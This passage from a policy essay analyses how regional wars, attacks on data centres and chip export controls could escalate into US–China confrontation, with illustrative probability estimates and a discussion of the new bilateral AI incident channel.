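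A string of American outages in November 2026 raised the same question in a milder form. Within about a week, failures disrupted banks, hundreds of millions of Microsoft users and more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate faults caused by maintenance and technical changes, and that no state had attacked. Aviation officials traced one nationwide halt to new routers that had flooded their network. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge Clayton's conclusion.

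President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen the next day as planned. If the outages had come while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan, far fewer people in Washington would have accepted that routers had caused them.

Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies were probably rushing to patch flaws that AI tools had uncovered. If AI makes innocent failures more common, officials should be slower to suspect sabotage. Doubling the chance of an ordinary fault in the example to 20% cuts the suspicion of China from 48% to 32%. But more frequent faults would also make sabotage easier to hide.

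### Two armies depend on foreign models

Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, and Cambodia, which relies on China for much of its military equipment, fought twice in 2025. If they fought again in a few years, Thai gunners might choose targets with an American model that runs in an American company's cloud, while Cambodian officers used a Chinese model. If shells then hit a hospital, the United States and China would each face a demand to cut off the side it supports.

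A government that sold shells five years ago can deny responsibility for a war, but a company that runs a model in its own data centre aids the fighting with every answer and could stop within minutes. Beijing could therefore accuse Washington of taking part for as long as the Thai army stayed connected to an American company's model, and Washington could make the same accusation against Beijing. Both governments would be open to this charge before either had decided to get involved.

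Suppliers have cut off armies before. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images provided through an American government programme. That September Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported that Israel was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. No rival great power reacted forcefully to any of these decisions.

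If the United States and China both cut off their clients, they would be acting as joint brokers, much as they did in South Asia in 2008. But China would be less able to do this, because Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Once the Cambodian army had the files and enough chips, Beijing could not switch the model off. Washington might dismiss this explanation as an excuse and disable the servers with a cyberattack. If a Chinese company owned those servers, the United States would have attacked Chinese compute, completing the fourth link.

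A client that expected to lose access to its model would also have reason to attack before the cut-off, much as Israel used the extra hours Kissinger gave it in 1973 to keep fighting. For now, an army can aim artillery without a language model, so losing one would matter less than losing supplies of ammunition or satellite images. The danger will grow as armies depend more on these systems.

### A regional crisis becomes the occasion for chip controls

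On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither government moved its forces, so this was an ordinary trade dispute.

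The same measure would look different in a military crisis. In one scenario, North Korean artillery kills forty people on a South Korean island, and China refuses to condemn the attack. An American carrier heads for the Yellow Sea. That evening, officials in Washington who have long wanted a total ban persuade the president to cut off every Chinese company that rents American chips abroad. Beijing has to guess whether this is punishment over Korea or the start of a larger conflict.

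China could respond by stopping exports of gallium, which is used in military radars, and antimony, which is used in ammunition. The Pentagon would then have to make the same guess about China's intentions. China has banned exports of these metals to the United States before, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes.

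If the United States would have imposed the chip ban within a few months anyway, North Korea affected only its timing. But a ban is much more alarming when an aircraft carrier arrives at the same time.

After Japan occupied southern Indochina in 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from America. Japan's leaders watched their reserves shrink and decided to go to war before the oil ran out. A cutoff of chips is a weaker trigger because using chips does not consume them. Chinese companies would keep the chips they own, and China also makes its own, as Trump pointed out after the Shenzhen summit. A ban on new chips would take years to have its full effect, which leaves time to negotiate. A cutoff of rented computing would be more like the oil embargo, since users would lose access at once.

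### What binds the patrons, and what holds them back

China and the United States have made very different promises to their clients.

| Client | Patron | What the patron has promised |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | China | Immediate military help if an armed attack puts it in a state of war (1961 treaty) |
| South Korea | United States | To act against an armed attack in the Pacific area, under its constitutional processes (1953 treaty) |
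| Taiwan | United States | Defensive weapons and the capacity to resist force, but no promise to fight (1979 law) |
| Pakistan | China | Arms and close cooperation, with no duty to fight |
| Iran | China | Economic and security cooperation (2021 agreement), with no duty to fight |

China's only mutual defense treaty is with North Korea. Its wording is stronger than the American treaty with South Korea, but it applies only if North Korea is attacked. In 2017 an editorial in a state-run Chinese newspaper argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first at American territory and the United States retaliated, but should intervene if the Americans and South Koreans tried to overthrow the North Korean government. The editorial does not bind Beijing, but its reasoning is consistent with the treaty.

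The Korean peninsula is the place where an attack on compute could trigger treaty commitments on both sides. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If North Korean missiles destroyed their plants, the United States would face an attack on a treaty ally, and the roughly 28,500 American troops in South Korea might also come under fire. China could stay out if American aircraft only bombed the launchers, but staying out would be much harder if American troops moved north, as they did in 1950. North Korea also signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024, so Beijing is less able to restrain Pyongyang than it once was.

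Both governments have good reasons to stay out of regional wars outside Korea. China sells to both sides in most of these wars and buys much of its energy from the Gulf. The United States was still fighting Iran in early December 2026, and its arms makers need Chinese metals. They also agree on some regional questions that might divide them. In September, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon and opposed tolls on international waterways, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A patron may still intervene without having promised to, as the United States did in Korea in 1950, so the lack of a treaty weakens the third link but does not break it.

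### Multiplying the links

Invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.3 chance that a regional attack badly damages American-owned compute, a 0.5 chance that the United States then takes sides, a 0.2 chance that China responds to the American move, and a 0.1 chance that its response leads to a direct confrontation. The chance of the whole chain is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003

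This is 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. If the attack also killed Chinese engineers, China might be three times as likely to respond. That would raise the third probability to 0.6 and the risk to 0.9% a year, or nearly 9% over ten years. Halving any one of the four probabilities would halve the risk, so better air defences around data centres could help as much as better diplomacy with Beijing.

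Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one is the probability of that link given that the earlier ones have occurred. Averages over all years can be badly misleading because hostility between the United States and China makes several links more likely at once. The next table assumes that one year in five is tense, with the same four averages as before.

| Link | Calm year | Tense year | Average year | Once earlier links have held |
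|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on American-owned compute | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| United States takes sides | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| China responds | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Direct confrontation | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Whole chain | 0.01% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The true risk in this example is 2.9% a year, almost ten times the estimate based on averages, and nearly all of it comes from the tense years. If the United States has taken sides, the year is probably tense, which also makes a Chinese response more likely.

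A stronger second link also weakens the third when fear of a wider war brings in both patrons as brokers, as it has in South Asia.

### Taiwan's chip plants

If China attacked Taiwan's chip plants, it would be a party to the war from the start, so the only uncertain step before a direct confrontation would be whether the United States joined in. If the chance of that were 0.5, the chance of confrontation would also be 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the regional attack in the first calculation, which also assumed that the attack had already happened.

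The stakes are also higher for China. The Cold War superpowers mostly competed in regions that were not vital to them, and usually only one of them fought there directly. Litwak (2023), in *Tripolar Instability*, argues that these limits kept escalation in check but do not apply to Taiwan, which China regards as a vital interest. In 2021 and 2022 President Biden said four times that the United States was committed to defending the island, and each time his aides played down the remark. American law still leaves open whether the United States would defend it.

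Taiwan could become a third party in a narrower sense if it damaged its chip plants itself. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants to deter an invasion, but Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands. If a plant burned down during a blockade, China, Taiwan and the United States would all be plausible culprits, and each would have a reason to blame one of the others.

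### The US–China channel for AI incidents

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presents the channel as a way to calm serious incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI, and its next round is in November.

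In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents through the channel. China's foreign ministry has described the dialogue more broadly, as a path towards global governance of AI with the United Nations at its centre.

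According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly. The dialogue began earlier, with a first round in September during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. The two governments had set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether officials met that day.

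Bessent said after the summit that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written agreement would bind only the United States and China, so it would not stop a client from letting software choose an American or Chinese data centre as a target.

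Neither government has said what kinds of events would justify using the US–China AI incident channel or what information they would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three specialists suggest what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects alerts when an AI agent breaks into websites or other systems in either country, but says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include deliberate attacks that use AI.

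A cyberattack by a third party with AI tools would fit Sisson's description, and a rogue agent would fit Triolo's. A missile that hit a data centre might fit neither, because AI would be the target rather than the cause. Bessent has come closest to mentioning third parties, saying that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such talks would help keep dangerous tools away from a plotter but would not commit either government to call the other after an attack. The 1973 agreement required urgent consultation when disputes between other countries risked nuclear war between the superpowers, although that requirement failed on the night of the alert.

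A short addition would fill the gap by committing each government to contact the other within hours of any serious damage to a large data centre, and before retaliating, whoever seemed responsible. The two governments could also agree in advance which technical records to exchange, because a victim will not accept a denial without evidence.

The channel's place in the two bureaucracies may matter as much as its wording. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng run the dialogue alongside the trade talks, so a dispute over chips or rare metals could interrupt it when the two governments need it most. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
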